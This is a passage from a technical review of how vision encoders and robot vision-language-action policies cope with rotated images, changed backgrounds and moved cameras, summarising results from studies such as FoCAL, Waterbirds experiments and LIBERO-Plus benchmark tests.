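An encoder that gave every picture the same vector would score 1.00 for feature similarity at every rotation angle but would be unable to recognise any object, so this score alone is not a reliable way to rank encoders.

Suppose a robot has a stored picture of an upright red mug. It now sees the red mug lying on its side next to an upright blue mug. The table gives invented similarities between each mug and the stored picture for two encoders.

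| Encoder | Red mug on its side | Blue mug standing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Encoder A seems nearly invariant to rotation but wrongly matches the blue mug, while Encoder B matches the right object even though its feature changes far more. A useful test therefore checks whether an object's feature is closer to that of the same object rotated than to that of a different object, preferably a similar one. An experimenter can compare encoders fairly by counting how often this is true.

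The similarity curves for written characters compare each character only with rotated copies of itself, so they can't show whether SigLIP handles rotation better than DINOv2 or just gives similar features to all black strokes on a white background. Results for Idefics2, a vision-language model built on a frozen SigLIP encoder, are a reason for caution. When shown two characters from the Tengwar script and asked whether one was a rotated version of the other, the model said yes to 99.3% of the true pairs and to every false pair. It had a similar bias toward yes in most of the other scripts.

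The study attributes Idefics2's errors to its language part not using the features properly. This may be right, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the opposite error, recognising only 2.0% of the true Omniglot pairs, even though its encoder also kept high similarities. Similarities between different characters would help to show whether the language part or the encoder is at fault.

### How vision-language models judge turned pictures

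Larger models did much better on the same question, especially with photographs. The table gives the percentage of true pairs each model recognised and, for GPT-5.2, the percentage of false pairs it rejected. The photographs and sketches were rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees.

| Pictures | GPT-5.2, true pairs | GPT-5.2, false pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true pairs | Qwen3-VL-30B, true pairs |
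|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 |
| Sketches | 84.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 5.7 |
| Omniglot characters | 70.2 | 80.9 | 55.1 | 13.5 |
| Printed English letters | 53.4 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 31.6 |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1 | 96.6 | 37.0 | 12.0 |

The difference in rotation angles doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lower scores on characters. When the team turned photographs and sketches by 10 to 90 degrees, like the characters, GPT-5.2 recognised 97.9% of the true photograph pairs and 91.6% of the true sketch pairs, though white corners in the tilted pictures may have helped.

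*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* concludes that the models rely on familiar content instead of working out the geometry. The gap between photographs and sketches fits this, but GPT-5.2 recognised fewer true pairs of English letters than of mostly unfamiliar Omniglot characters. It was more inclined to answer "yes" for Omniglot, and its overall accuracy was almost the same for both (74.3% for printed letters and 75.6% for Omniglot). Photographs may be easier because a false pair shows two different photographs, so a model can reject it by comparing colours and backgrounds. Nine people who judged 60 pairs of characters made no mistakes.

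In another experiment, training only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe sketches, with no examples of rotation, raised the share of rotated sketches it recognised from 12.7% to 81.5%. The model still rejected every false pair. The vision encoder was frozen, so its features must already have contained the information needed to recognise the rotated sketches.

A model can recognise a turned copy of an image without knowing which way it was turned. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) showed models one photograph at a time and asked how far it was turned counterclockwise. GPT-5 was right for all upright photographs, 81% of those turned by 180 degrees, 41% of those turned by 90 degrees and 59% of those turned by 270. People scored at least 97% at every angle. GPT-5's average on the sideways photographs was 50%, which is what a model would score if it could tell that a photograph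 was sideways but had to guess the direction. A robot that guessed wrong when straightening a sideways photograph would turn it upside down.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. The scores show a weakness in these older models but don't measure how current ones perform.

### Turning the picture upright

When a camera is rolled, the simplest remedy is to rotate the image back before encoding it. A robot arm can do this without a vision model by calculating the angle of its wrist camera from its joint positions.

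When the angle is unknown, software can try several. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, present FoCAL, which makes eight copies of a picture, 45 degrees apart, and keeps the most typical one. It chooses the turn t with the lowest total

E(t) = γ₁·E_CLIP(t) + γ₂·E_diffusion(t)

The CLIP term is low when the copy strongly matches one category name. The other term comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise. This term is low when the model accurately predicts the noise FoCAL added to the copy, as it usually does for ordinary-looking pictures. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights.

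The table shows CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Correction | Upright pictures | Randomly turned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| FoCAL | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| exact angle known | 77.1 | 75.3 |

FoCAL recovers most of the loss, but it sometimes turns a picture that was already upright. If a share p of the pictures arrives randomly turned, accuracy is 77.1 − 10.1p without FoCAL and 75.2 − 1.3p with it, so FoCAL helps only if p is above about 22%. A camera fixed to a robot's body would rarely produce that many turned pictures. FoCAL also has to create and score every copy, which takes far more computation than a single pass through CLIP. Singhal and colleagues suggest running it only when needed. In a preliminary test, they detected whether a picture was upright with 95% accuracy by comparing it with two copies turned 90 degrees, one in each direction.

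Correcting an image's rotation before the robot computes any features can also help. On photographs rotated by random quarter turns, FoCAL raised Segment Anything's average precision from 62.1 to 65.9, close to the 66.3 the model reached when the exact angle was known.

When a mug falls towards the camera, rotating the picture can't restore the original view, because different surfaces of the mug are now visible. To handle such changes, Singhal and colleagues used TRELLIS, a model that generates a 3D object from one picture, and chose the most typical of the object's rendered views. They tested this on video frames for which the classifier had given the right label a probability below 0.3. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating the frames at random raised it to 38.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the choice of frames, since almost any change helps when the classifier is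 already wrong.

### Using several copies, or training with rotation

A system can also combine its answers for several copies of an image. Niu and colleagues showed GPT-4o four copies of each photograph, each turned by a different amount, then subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the most common result. Suppose a photograph is already turned by 270 degrees, and the model always mistakes 270 for 90 but gets the other angles right. With further turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the copies are at 270, 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so the model answers 90, 0, 90 and 180. Subtracting the added turns gives 90, 270, 270 and 270, and the most common result, 270, is correct.

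With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%, but its accuracy on upside-down photographs fell from 85% to 80%. The vote takes four calls to the model and assumes that images are rotated only by quarter turns. Handling finer angles would require more copies of the image.

The same idea works for features. If R is a quarter turn, the average

g(x) = [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)] / 4

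is exactly invariant to quarter turns, because turning the picture only changes the order of the four terms. For the invented mug feature above, the average is (0.8, 0, 0). The number for "mug" survives and the ring cancels out, so the robot can no longer read the angle. A system could instead keep all four scores for a phrase and use the highest, which also records the turn that produced it.

Training on rotated pictures moves the extra computation to training, so the network needs only one pass per picture in use. Singhal and colleagues report that a network trained this way reached 80.2% accuracy on upright CIFAR-100 pictures and 74.1% on rotated ones. FoCAL, combined with a network trained for a similar correction method, reached 83.8% and 82.2%. On STL10, another collection of small photographs, training with rotation did better on upright pictures (98.1% against 96.2%) and slightly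 worse on rotated ones (95.0% against 95.6%).

A developer can also train a model to report an image's rotation instead of ignoring it, but this had limited success when Niu and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 1,000 photographs. The model's accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, while gains at 90 degrees repeatedly came with losses at 270 degrees, and vice versa.

### The upside-down cup

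Rotation invariance helps a robot find a cup in any orientation, but it makes it harder to identify the right one when a person asks for "the upside-down cup". If the system turns each object's crop upright before encoding it, or averages over rotated copies, it removes the orientation information needed to follow the request. Training on rotated images can have the same effect.

The encoder's original features may not be enough either. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* reports that CLIP recognised oddly posed objects slightly better when the text mentioned the pose, as in "an upside-down forklift". This suggests that CLIP links the words to the pose to some extent, but a slight gain in recognising objects is weak evidence that it could choose between an upside-down cup and an upright one.

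A robot could identify upside-down cups in two steps. It would first find all the cups with a method that tolerates rotation, then determine each cup's orientation relative to the room. If the whole camera image needs no rotation but the crop of one cup matches "cup" best after a turn of 180 degrees, that cup is probably upside down. The robot needs to check the whole image because an upside-down camera would make every upright cup look upside down. This method would be unreliable for a straight-sided beaker, which looks almost the same either way up. A depth camera that shows whether the top is open would be a better guide in that case.

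## Changes of background

Moving a mug from the sink to a desk changes the feature of the whole image, or of a loose crop, even if every pixel of the mug stays the same. The whole-image feature depends on every patch, and if the mug covers 49 of 196 patches, the other three quarters show something else.

The network could learn to ignore those patches, but CLIP's training does little to encourage this. Captions describe scenes in which certain objects and places often appear together, so a sink in the picture helps the model pick out a caption about mugs. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) suggests that the background can become a more reliable cue than the object itself when a kind of object varies a lot in appearance but its usual setting does not.

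### An object part and a background part

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a simple model of this mixture, in which the feature of a scene is roughly a sum:

f(scene) ≈ o + b

Here o depends on the object and b on the background. The test used 300,000 composites, each made by pasting an object cut from a COCO photograph onto a random background. The feature of each composite was compared with the sum of the features of the object alone and the background alone. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

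These scores are weaker evidence than they look. An encoder that ignored the background completely would give the composite the same feature as the object alone, and it would still score √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the object's feature and the background's. With c = 0.5, the score is 0.87, higher than CLIP's. The same problem affects a parallel test of CLIP's text encoder, in which the vector for two words together had a cosine of 0.90 with the sum of their separate vectors. The two words had an average cosine of 0.61 with each other, so a vector that left one of them out would also have scored 0.90.

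A second experiment supports the model better. Zaazou and Thomas pasted one object onto up to 40 backgrounds and averaged the features. As the number of backgrounds grew, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of the backgrounds, as expected if each feature contains a background part that averaging dilutes. The sum is a useful approximation, at least for CLIP and SigLIP 2.

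### Why finding is easier than naming

Suppose a mug and a bowl stand by the same sink, and their crops have the features o₁ + b and o₂ + b. To find the mug, the robot compares both with the phrase vector t. The difference between the scores is:

t · (o₁ + b) − t · (o₂ + b) = t · (o₁ − o₂)

The background cancels, like the common direction of the features in a map. To name the mug, the robot instead compares one feature with two words, t and t′:

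t · (o₁ + b) − t′ · (o₁ + b) = (t − t′) · o₁ + (t − t′) · b

Here the background stays in, and it favours whichever word fits the surroundings better.

In an invented example with three numbers per vector, let "mug" be (1, 0, 0), "bowl" (0, 1, 0) and "tap" (0, 0, 1). The mug's part is (0.3, 0.2, 0), the bowl's part is (0.2, 0.3, 0), and the sink adds (0, 0, 0.6) to both. The scores before normalising are:

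| Crop | "mug" | "bowl" | "tap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug by the sink | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| bowl by the sink | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A robot looking for the mug picks the right crop when it compares the values in the first column, but it calls the mug a tap when it chooses a name by comparing the values in the first row.

Cosine similarity also divides each score by the length of the feature, which makes the cancellation inexact. Both features have length 0.7, so their cosines with "mug" are 0.43 and 0.29. The mug still scores higher, but the margin of 0.14 is half of what it would be without the sink. The order can change if one crop contains more background than the other. If the bowl fills its crop and receives only a quarter of the sink's part, its feature is (0.2, 0.3, 0.15), with length 0.39. Its cosine with "mug" rises to 0.51, above the mug's 0.43, so the robot picks the bowl.

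The background's effect on the scores does not cancel at all when the candidate objects are in different places. When a robot searches a whole flat, for example, a coffee machine might raise the score for "mug" of every object beside it, but not of a mug on the bathroom shelf.

### What the tests found

Nearly all the experiments on backgrounds test whether a model can name an object, so they measure the less favourable case. The best-known test set, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Researchers report the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because a model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

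In tests by Zaazou and Thomas, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at telling waterbirds from landbirds was 74.5% on average but 51.3% for the worst group, about the same as guessing. When a linear classifier was trained on CLIP's frozen features using only images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, its accuracy for the worst group was 24.5%, so it had mostly learned to recognise the background. The same could happen to a robot that learns the word "mug" from five photographs taken at the same sink.

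To measure the background's contribution directly, Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, removed the birds from Waterbirds pictures and measured how much better the remaining background matched one label than the other. They then did the same for the complete pictures. In a random sample of 1,500 images from Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the background and the complete picture tended to match the same label better. The additive model predicts this, since the background's contribution is one of the two terms in the sum. Part of the correlation may simply arise because most waterbirds in the Waterbirds pictures appear over water.

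In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how well models recognize objects that don't fit their background. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in others, ranging from closely related to the original object to almost unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew for all 35 models, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best match to the worst. When shown only the backgrounds, six representative models still named the missing object correctly for 13.3% of them, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 names.

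In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues found pictures in which many patches pointed to the right category but the whole-image feature led to a wrong one. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. But in most of the additional errors on mismatched backgrounds, even the patches contained little evidence for the object, so better matching could not correct them.

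Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place 33 kinds of object on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no drop for some objects and more than 50 points for others. When the background was a railway track, CLIP's most frequent answers included "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", even for unrelated objects. None of these was the correct answer for any of the 33 objects (the closest was "electric locomotive"), so the track must have led CLIP to choose them. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a track but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller in the picture.

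The same study also suggests that the background does not explain every error. It located the parts of each picture that contributed most to CLIP's answer and classed an error as background-driven if those parts lay mostly outside the object. Only 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures were background-driven, while 43.7% were confusions between similar-looking things, such as two kinds of ape. For small objects, the background-driven share rose to 33.9%. Both background-driven shares may be too low, because the background can decide a close choice between two apes even if most of the match comes from the ape's face.

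The background affects action recognition even more than object recognition. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on videos in which a person performing one action appears against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models received the middle frame and 400 possible labels. CLIP's label matched the person's action in 4.3% of the videos and the background's action in 15.1%. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 4.1% and 20.0%.

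The result varied greatly with the background. With the set of a weather forecast as the background, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" in 89% of cases, but with a background from a clarinet video, it never answered "playing clarinet". People play the clarinet in many places, so the place gives little information about the action. A single frame also shows little of the movement, which makes this test harder than naming an object such as a mug.

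### Four ways to reduce the background's influence

The simplest remedy is to crop the image tightly around the object, as many mapping systems already do. The object then fills more of the picture, but some background remains.

After a mask removes the background, the system has to fill the area with something, and even a blank fill may favour one word over another. In Wu and Cai's tests on Waterbirds, masking everything except the bird raised the worst group's accuracy from 45.3% to 56.5%, while filling the background with random noise lowered it to 33.9%. Their method, SegDebias, raised it to 71.6% by adjusting the background until it matched all the candidate labels equally well, then putting the bird back. The adjustment requires a list of labels, so a robot would have to repeat it whenever the list changed.

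A third remedy leaves the picture alone and corrects the feature. If u is a direction of length 1 that stands for a background, the system subtracts the feature's component along it:

f′ = f − (f · u)u

In the invented example, removing the direction (0, 0, 1) restores the mug's own part exactly. It also makes "tap" score zero for every object, including the tap. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) broke CLIP's features into 50 directions, used text descriptions to identify those that stood for backgrounds, and rebuilt the features without them. The method needs no retraining and almost no computation per image, but it assumes that object and background occupy separate directions.

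The fourth remedy is to retrain the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas based their method on the additive model:

1. They pasted each bird onto several random backgrounds and averaged CLIP's features. The background parts should average out to about the same vector for every bird.
2. They trained the encoder to produce this average for the same bird on any new background.

A linear classifier on the retrained features reached 91.8% accuracy on the worst group, even though the classifier's training data again had every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. A control encoder trained on the same composites with ordinary labels reached 71.4%.

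The method's success is weaker evidence for the additive model than one might expect, because most of the gain came from the second step, which maps many backgrounds to one target. When the first step used a single background per bird, and so averaged nothing, accuracy on the worst group was still 87.1%, compared with 92.1% for 16 backgrounds. The targets had to be meaningful, however. When random vectors replaced them, the encoder still scored 90.2% on Waterbirds but fell to 11.7% on real photographs of two other kinds of bird.

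The table shows zero-shot results on Waterbirds, in percent, before and after each remedy. The studies used different versions of CLIP, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, keeping half the patches (Zawish and Davy) | 50.8 → 67.3 | 77.8 → 80.3 |
| Mask with blank background (Wu and Cai) | 45.3 → 56.5 | 84.4 → 88.9 |
| Adjusted background (Wu and Cai) | 45.3 → 71.6 | 84.4 → 88.2 |
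| Background directions removed (Zhao and colleagues) | 38.1 → 60.7 | 84.8 → 89.6 |
| Encoder retrained (Zaazou and Thomas) | 51.3 → 72.1 | 74.5 → 87.3 |

Retraining has the most serious drawback, because CLIP can lose its ability to recognise scenes. The retrained CLIP recognised 0% of classrooms, down from 93%, and 2% of attics, down from 92%. A robot that uses CLIP to tell the kitchen from the bathroom would have to keep the original encoder as well. Retraining also needs cut-out objects, but 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, gave a result within 3% of that from about 5,000 birds. Accurate outlines helped more than extra birds did. The worst group's accuracy was 91.6% with exact masks and 82.5% with rectangular boxes.

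### When masking helps and when it hurts

Every remedy looks good on Waterbirds because its backgrounds are misleading by design. Zawish and Davy applied one masking method to eight datasets and got very different results. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for five of them.

| Collection | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars (cars in city or country settings) | 22.8 | 40.3 |
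| CelebA (faces) | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| MetaShifts (objects in 11 kinds of scene) | 86.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-9 (original and swapped backgrounds) | 87.5 | 26.3 |

Masking the background helped where one kind of background often appeared with the wrong object and was separate from the object in the picture. In CelebA, the misleading cue is the person's gender, which shows in the face, so masking the background cannot remove it. In MetaShifts, no single kind of background dominates.

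Zawish and Davy propose a score to predict the outcome without labelled answers. It is the average similarity between the background patches and a general phrase, such as "a photo of a bird", minus the average similarity between the object's patches and the same phrase. If the score is positive, the background matches the phrase better than the object does, and the developer should use masks. The sign of the score was correct for seven of the eight collections and wrong for MetaShifts. One of the seven was a tie, in which accuracy was zero with and without masks.

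The way the study separated object from background undermines this result. An automatic method divided each picture into regions. Where the researchers expected a misleading background, they treated the region that matched the phrase least as the object. For collections such as CelebA, they reversed the rule. The first rule guarantees that the background scores higher than the object, so the sign of the difference largely reflects what the researchers expected. A fairer test would take the outlines from a segmentation model that does not use the phrase.

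Poor outlines may also explain some of the drop in accuracy. On a collection of pet photographs, masking reduced the worst group's accuracy from 52.6% to zero, which suggests that the masks often removed the animal. When Bersch and colleagues used the high-quality outlines supplied with their photographs, removing the background lowered accuracy by only about 12 to 16 points. A developer can test this more directly by comparing masked and unmasked crops on a few dozen labelled pictures from the robot's kitchen.

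### The cup by the sink

Masking out the background removes useful information, even when the mask is perfect. For example, a blurred white object is more likely to be a cup if it is beside a sink. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that researchers are therefore wrong to dismiss every link between objects and backgrounds as spurious. They cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier trained on backgrounds was right for nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on objects got wrong.

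Probability theory shows how much the sink should count. Suppose the object is either a cup or a white computer mouse, and that its appearance and its location are independent once we know which it is. Then:

odds of a cup = (how much better a cup explains the appearance) × (how much more common cups are in this place)

If a blurred picture fits a cup and a computer mouse equally well, and cups are 20 times as common as mice by the sink, the odds of a cup are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If a sharp picture shows buttons and fits a mouse 100 times better than a cup, the odds of a cup fall to 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%, even though cups are still 20 times as common by the sink.

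Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of an appearance term and a place term. CLIP's comparison of two words has the same form, with one term for the object part and one for the background part, so adding a background part is a reasonable way to combine the evidence. But the size of the background part reflects pictures and captions from the web, and may not fit the robot's own kitchen. For example, a CLIP model trained on thousands of pictures of trains on tracks gives the track too much weight when an elephant is on it.

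Removing the background can make action recognition less accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained a video classifier on 50 actions and then trained it again on the segmented people alone. Errors that named the background's action fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on ordinary videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%. A model that received both versions and learned how to weight them reached 52.0% accuracy on ordinary videos, but it kept most of the bias, with background errors at 19.6%.

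Janouskova and colleagues choose between the two sources separately for each picture. A detector proposes crops and gives each a score w for how clearly it shows a complete object. The classifier names each crop with a confidence p, and the system selects the crop with the highest w·p. It uses that crop's name if

w·p > w₁·p(full)

and otherwise the name for the full picture. Here w₁ is the highest object score in the picture. If the selected crop also has that score, the rule just compares the two confidences. In one of their examples, CLIP called the crop of a car a plug with 46% confidence and the full picture a car with 80%, so the full picture decides. In another, it called the crop of an apple an apple with 99% confidence and the full picture a tennis ball with 89%, so the crop decides. The rule fails when a typical background makes the classifier confident and wrong.

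This sort of reasoning may work better in homes than in the outdoor scenes used in many tests. Bersch and colleagues found that nature scenes caused most of the interference. In a minority of scenes, more often human-made ones, objects unrelated to the scene were easier to recognise. They suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

A robot should therefore rely on context mainly when the object is hard to see, because it is far away, blurred or half hidden, and is in a place where such objects are usually found. Context helps little in choosing between a mug and a bowl by the same sink. It makes mistakes more likely when the robot is tidying up, because the objects it has to find are in the wrong place. If the crop and the full picture lead to different names, the robot can drive closer before it decides, so that the object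 fills more of the picture.

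## What happens when a robot acts on these features

Most tests of viewpoint, rotation and background check a label or a ranking. A robot also has to move its gripper, and a weakness in the features may then matter more or less. Some tasks don't need the detail that the encoder lost. But a robot can fail even with excellent features, because recognising a mug in a picture isn't enough to work out where to move the arm.

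### Three ways to miss the mug

A robot told to fetch the red mug may reach for the blue one. It may choose the right mug but misjudge its position, so that the gripper closes 10 centimetres away. Or it may reach the right place but fail to grasp the mug, for example because the gripper arrives at a bad angle. Choosing the wrong mug can result from errors in the features or in the matching. The other two faults can occur even when both are right, as in most of F3RM's failures with CLIP features.

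Robot tests usually report only the share of successful trials, which doesn't show which of the three faults caused the failures. Suppose a robot chooses the right mug in 95% of trials, locates it well enough in 90% of those, and grasps it in 90% of the trials where it has done both. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%. If a moved camera makes the robot locate the mug half as often, success falls to 38%. The same drop would occur if the robot chose the right mug half as often, but a better text encoder could help only with choosing the mug.

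### How policies use pretrained features

The most common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a vision-language model that developers fine-tune on demonstrations to output movements. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters. The smaller π0 and π0.5 add a component that uses flow matching to turn random numbers into a short sequence of movements in several steps.

Other designs keep the encoder frozen and train only the policy. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of input to the policy: one feature for the whole image, a grid of patch features, and ten "slots". Slots are features that compete with each other for patches, so each tends to describe one object or the background.

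A policy can also receive an explicit list of objects. In *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), a small trained network finds objects in frozen DINOv3 features and gives the policy each object's class, position and rotation. The policy also receives a compact description of the wrist camera's view and two TinyCLIP vectors, one for the image and one for the instruction. *Grounded Action Model* (GAM; Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to find the requested objects in 3D before the policy computes any movement. GAM then blanks out the image features of everything except those objects and the robot's arm.

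### Why a moved camera misleads the arm

A policy trained with one fixed camera can learn a direct link between places in the picture and places on the table. This link becomes wrong when the camera moves. The camera in the mapping example has a focal length of 600 pixels. If it is 1.5 metres from a mug and moves 10 centimetres to the right, the mug appears 600 × 0.10 / 1.5 = 40 pixels further left. A policy that still uses the old link reaches 10 centimetres to the left of the mug. Turning the camera by 5 degrees causes an error of about 13 centimetres.

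Neither change would make the mug much harder to recognise, and a more invariant feature would not prevent the error. The robot needs the mug's position relative to its arm, which it can get from a calibrated camera position or perhaps from where the arm appears in the picture. A camera on the wrist also helps, because it stays in the same position relative to the gripper.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as keeping the robot's action the same when the camera position changes. The right movement depends on the physical state of the scene and the instruction, not on where the camera is. Given the same instruction and two pictures of the same state from different camera positions, the policy should therefore produce the same movement, even if its internal features differ between the pictures.

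### Changing one factor at a time

Many developers test policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. Its four standard groups contain ten tasks each, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test repeats the training tasks with only tiny shifts in the objects' positions. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating movements it has memorised.

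*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors one at a time and tested ten policies. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with a changed camera and 1,076 with changed background textures. Under the official rules, policies train only on the original demonstrations and try each variant once.

The table shows success rates in percent. The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues. The others are newer results from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested the policy ABot-M0; *ΔWAM* (2026); and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose policy is MCF-Proto. A dash means no figure is available.

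| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Background | Wording | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.1 | 83.9 | – |
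| ΔWAM | – | 60.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 58.4 |
| MCF-Proto | – | 69.7 | 66.0 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 82.1 |

Changing the background only slightly reduced these policies' performance, even though it can greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy at naming objects. One likely reason is that the policies don't have to name anything. They were trained on a few dozen tasks with the same objects, so a changed tabletop seldom makes it hard to select the right action.

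Moving the camera lowered scores much more, and changing the arm's starting pose often lowered them as much. The pose change leaves the objects and the room camera where they were, so difficulty recognising the objects is an unlikely cause of the drop. ΔWAM nearly solved the starting-pose problem but not the camera problem, so the two are separable. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score for cameras does not by itself show that cameras matter more in general.

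OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved room camera fell from 59.7% to 16.8% when the wrist camera was removed. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced the room camera's picture with a black image but kept the wrist view. Two policies still succeeded in about 43% of cases, and a third in about 67%.

### Whether the policies use the instruction

Rewording the instruction also did relatively little harm, but this doesn't show that the policies understand paraphrases. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the LIBERO-Object tasks hardly changed. Success dropped substantially only on the group of long tasks. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the policy tended to carry out the original task.

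Zhou and colleagues observed other forms of the same behavior. A policy instructed to pick up salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When they removed the bottle and put nothing there, the gripper closed on empty space. Nonsense such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction. These policies had not linked "salad dressing" to a bottle in any useful sense, because the scene alone triggered the familiar movement.

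A robot policy can rely on an object's position instead of its name. Singh and Kanjilal report that, in tests that moved the target by fixed steps, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when the shift exceeded 14 centimetres. To an observer, this would look like an error in locating the object, but the policy may not have been locating the object at all.

However, the scores for changed tasks need a correction. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's loader takes the instruction from the file name, which stays the same when the benchmark changes the task. A policy run with the usual test program therefore receives the old instruction but has to achieve the new goal. It also never sees the reworded instructions meant to test its language ability. Nobody has established which published scores this affects.

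An independent test, which Singh and Kanjilal cite from an online discussion, gave π0.5 the correct instructions. Its success rate on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%, and reached 53% in the LIBERO-Spatial group. So π0.5 uses the instruction to some extent, and the published average of 1% understates its performance.

### Giving the policy objects instead of a whole picture

An explicit object list might help a policy that repeats old movements because nothing forces it to locate the object. RageVLA combines such a list with rearranged training data. Singh and Kanjilal placed LIBERO's objects and furniture at random positions, adapted the human movements to the new layouts, and kept only the movements that succeeded in simulation. This gave them 132,610 training examples. The object finder missed fewer than 1% of the objects in new layouts, with a median position error of 2.7 millimetres.

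RageVLA averaged 72% success on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5. On changed tasks it reached 52%, twice the corrected figure for π0.5. Its lead on changed tasks came from the LIBERO-Object group and the long tasks, while π0.5 did slightly better in the other two groups.

A direct test shows that the policy uses the positions. Singh and Kanjilal kept the camera images the same but gave each object in the list the position of another, and success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target object 14 centimetres along the table, RageVLA succeeded in 88% of 200 attempts and π0.5 in 60%. At 28 centimetres, the figures were 87% and 11%.

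All of this took place in simulation, and the object finder recognises only LIBERO's objects. It also uses the known camera position to convert a place in the image into a position on the table. If someone bumped the camera and did not recalibrate it, every position in the list would be wrong.

GAM accepts more kinds of request because its 3D model can find objects from a phrase, a click or a box. It averaged 61% success across 16 LIBERO-PRO settings, compared with a published 53% for π0.5. Using the corrected scores for π0.5 on changed tasks would raise its average to about 60%, which would remove most of GAM's overall lead. GAM's advantage is more convincing when objects are moved. It succeeded 60% of the time in LIBERO-Spatial and 47% in LIBERO-Object, compared with 20% and 17% for π0.5.

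On a real two-armed robot, GAM and π0.5 each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials under familiar conditions. After the scene's appearance changed, GAM succeeded in 17 and π0.5 in 4. But a person had marked GAM's targets with clicks or boxes, while π0.5 had to find them from words. The trials show that GAM can act on a chosen object in a changed scene, but they didn't test how well it could choose the object on its own.

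Slots need no object names or outlines. Chapin and colleagues compared them with frozen DINOv2 patch features, using the same kind of backbone for both. They tested a real robot arm on four tasks, with 12 trials per task in each condition. With patch features, the arm succeeded in 6% of trials with added objects and 8% with new textures. With slots, it succeeded in 27% and 29%. Training the slot model on robot videos instead of ordinary photographs raised the slot success rates to 37% and 44%.

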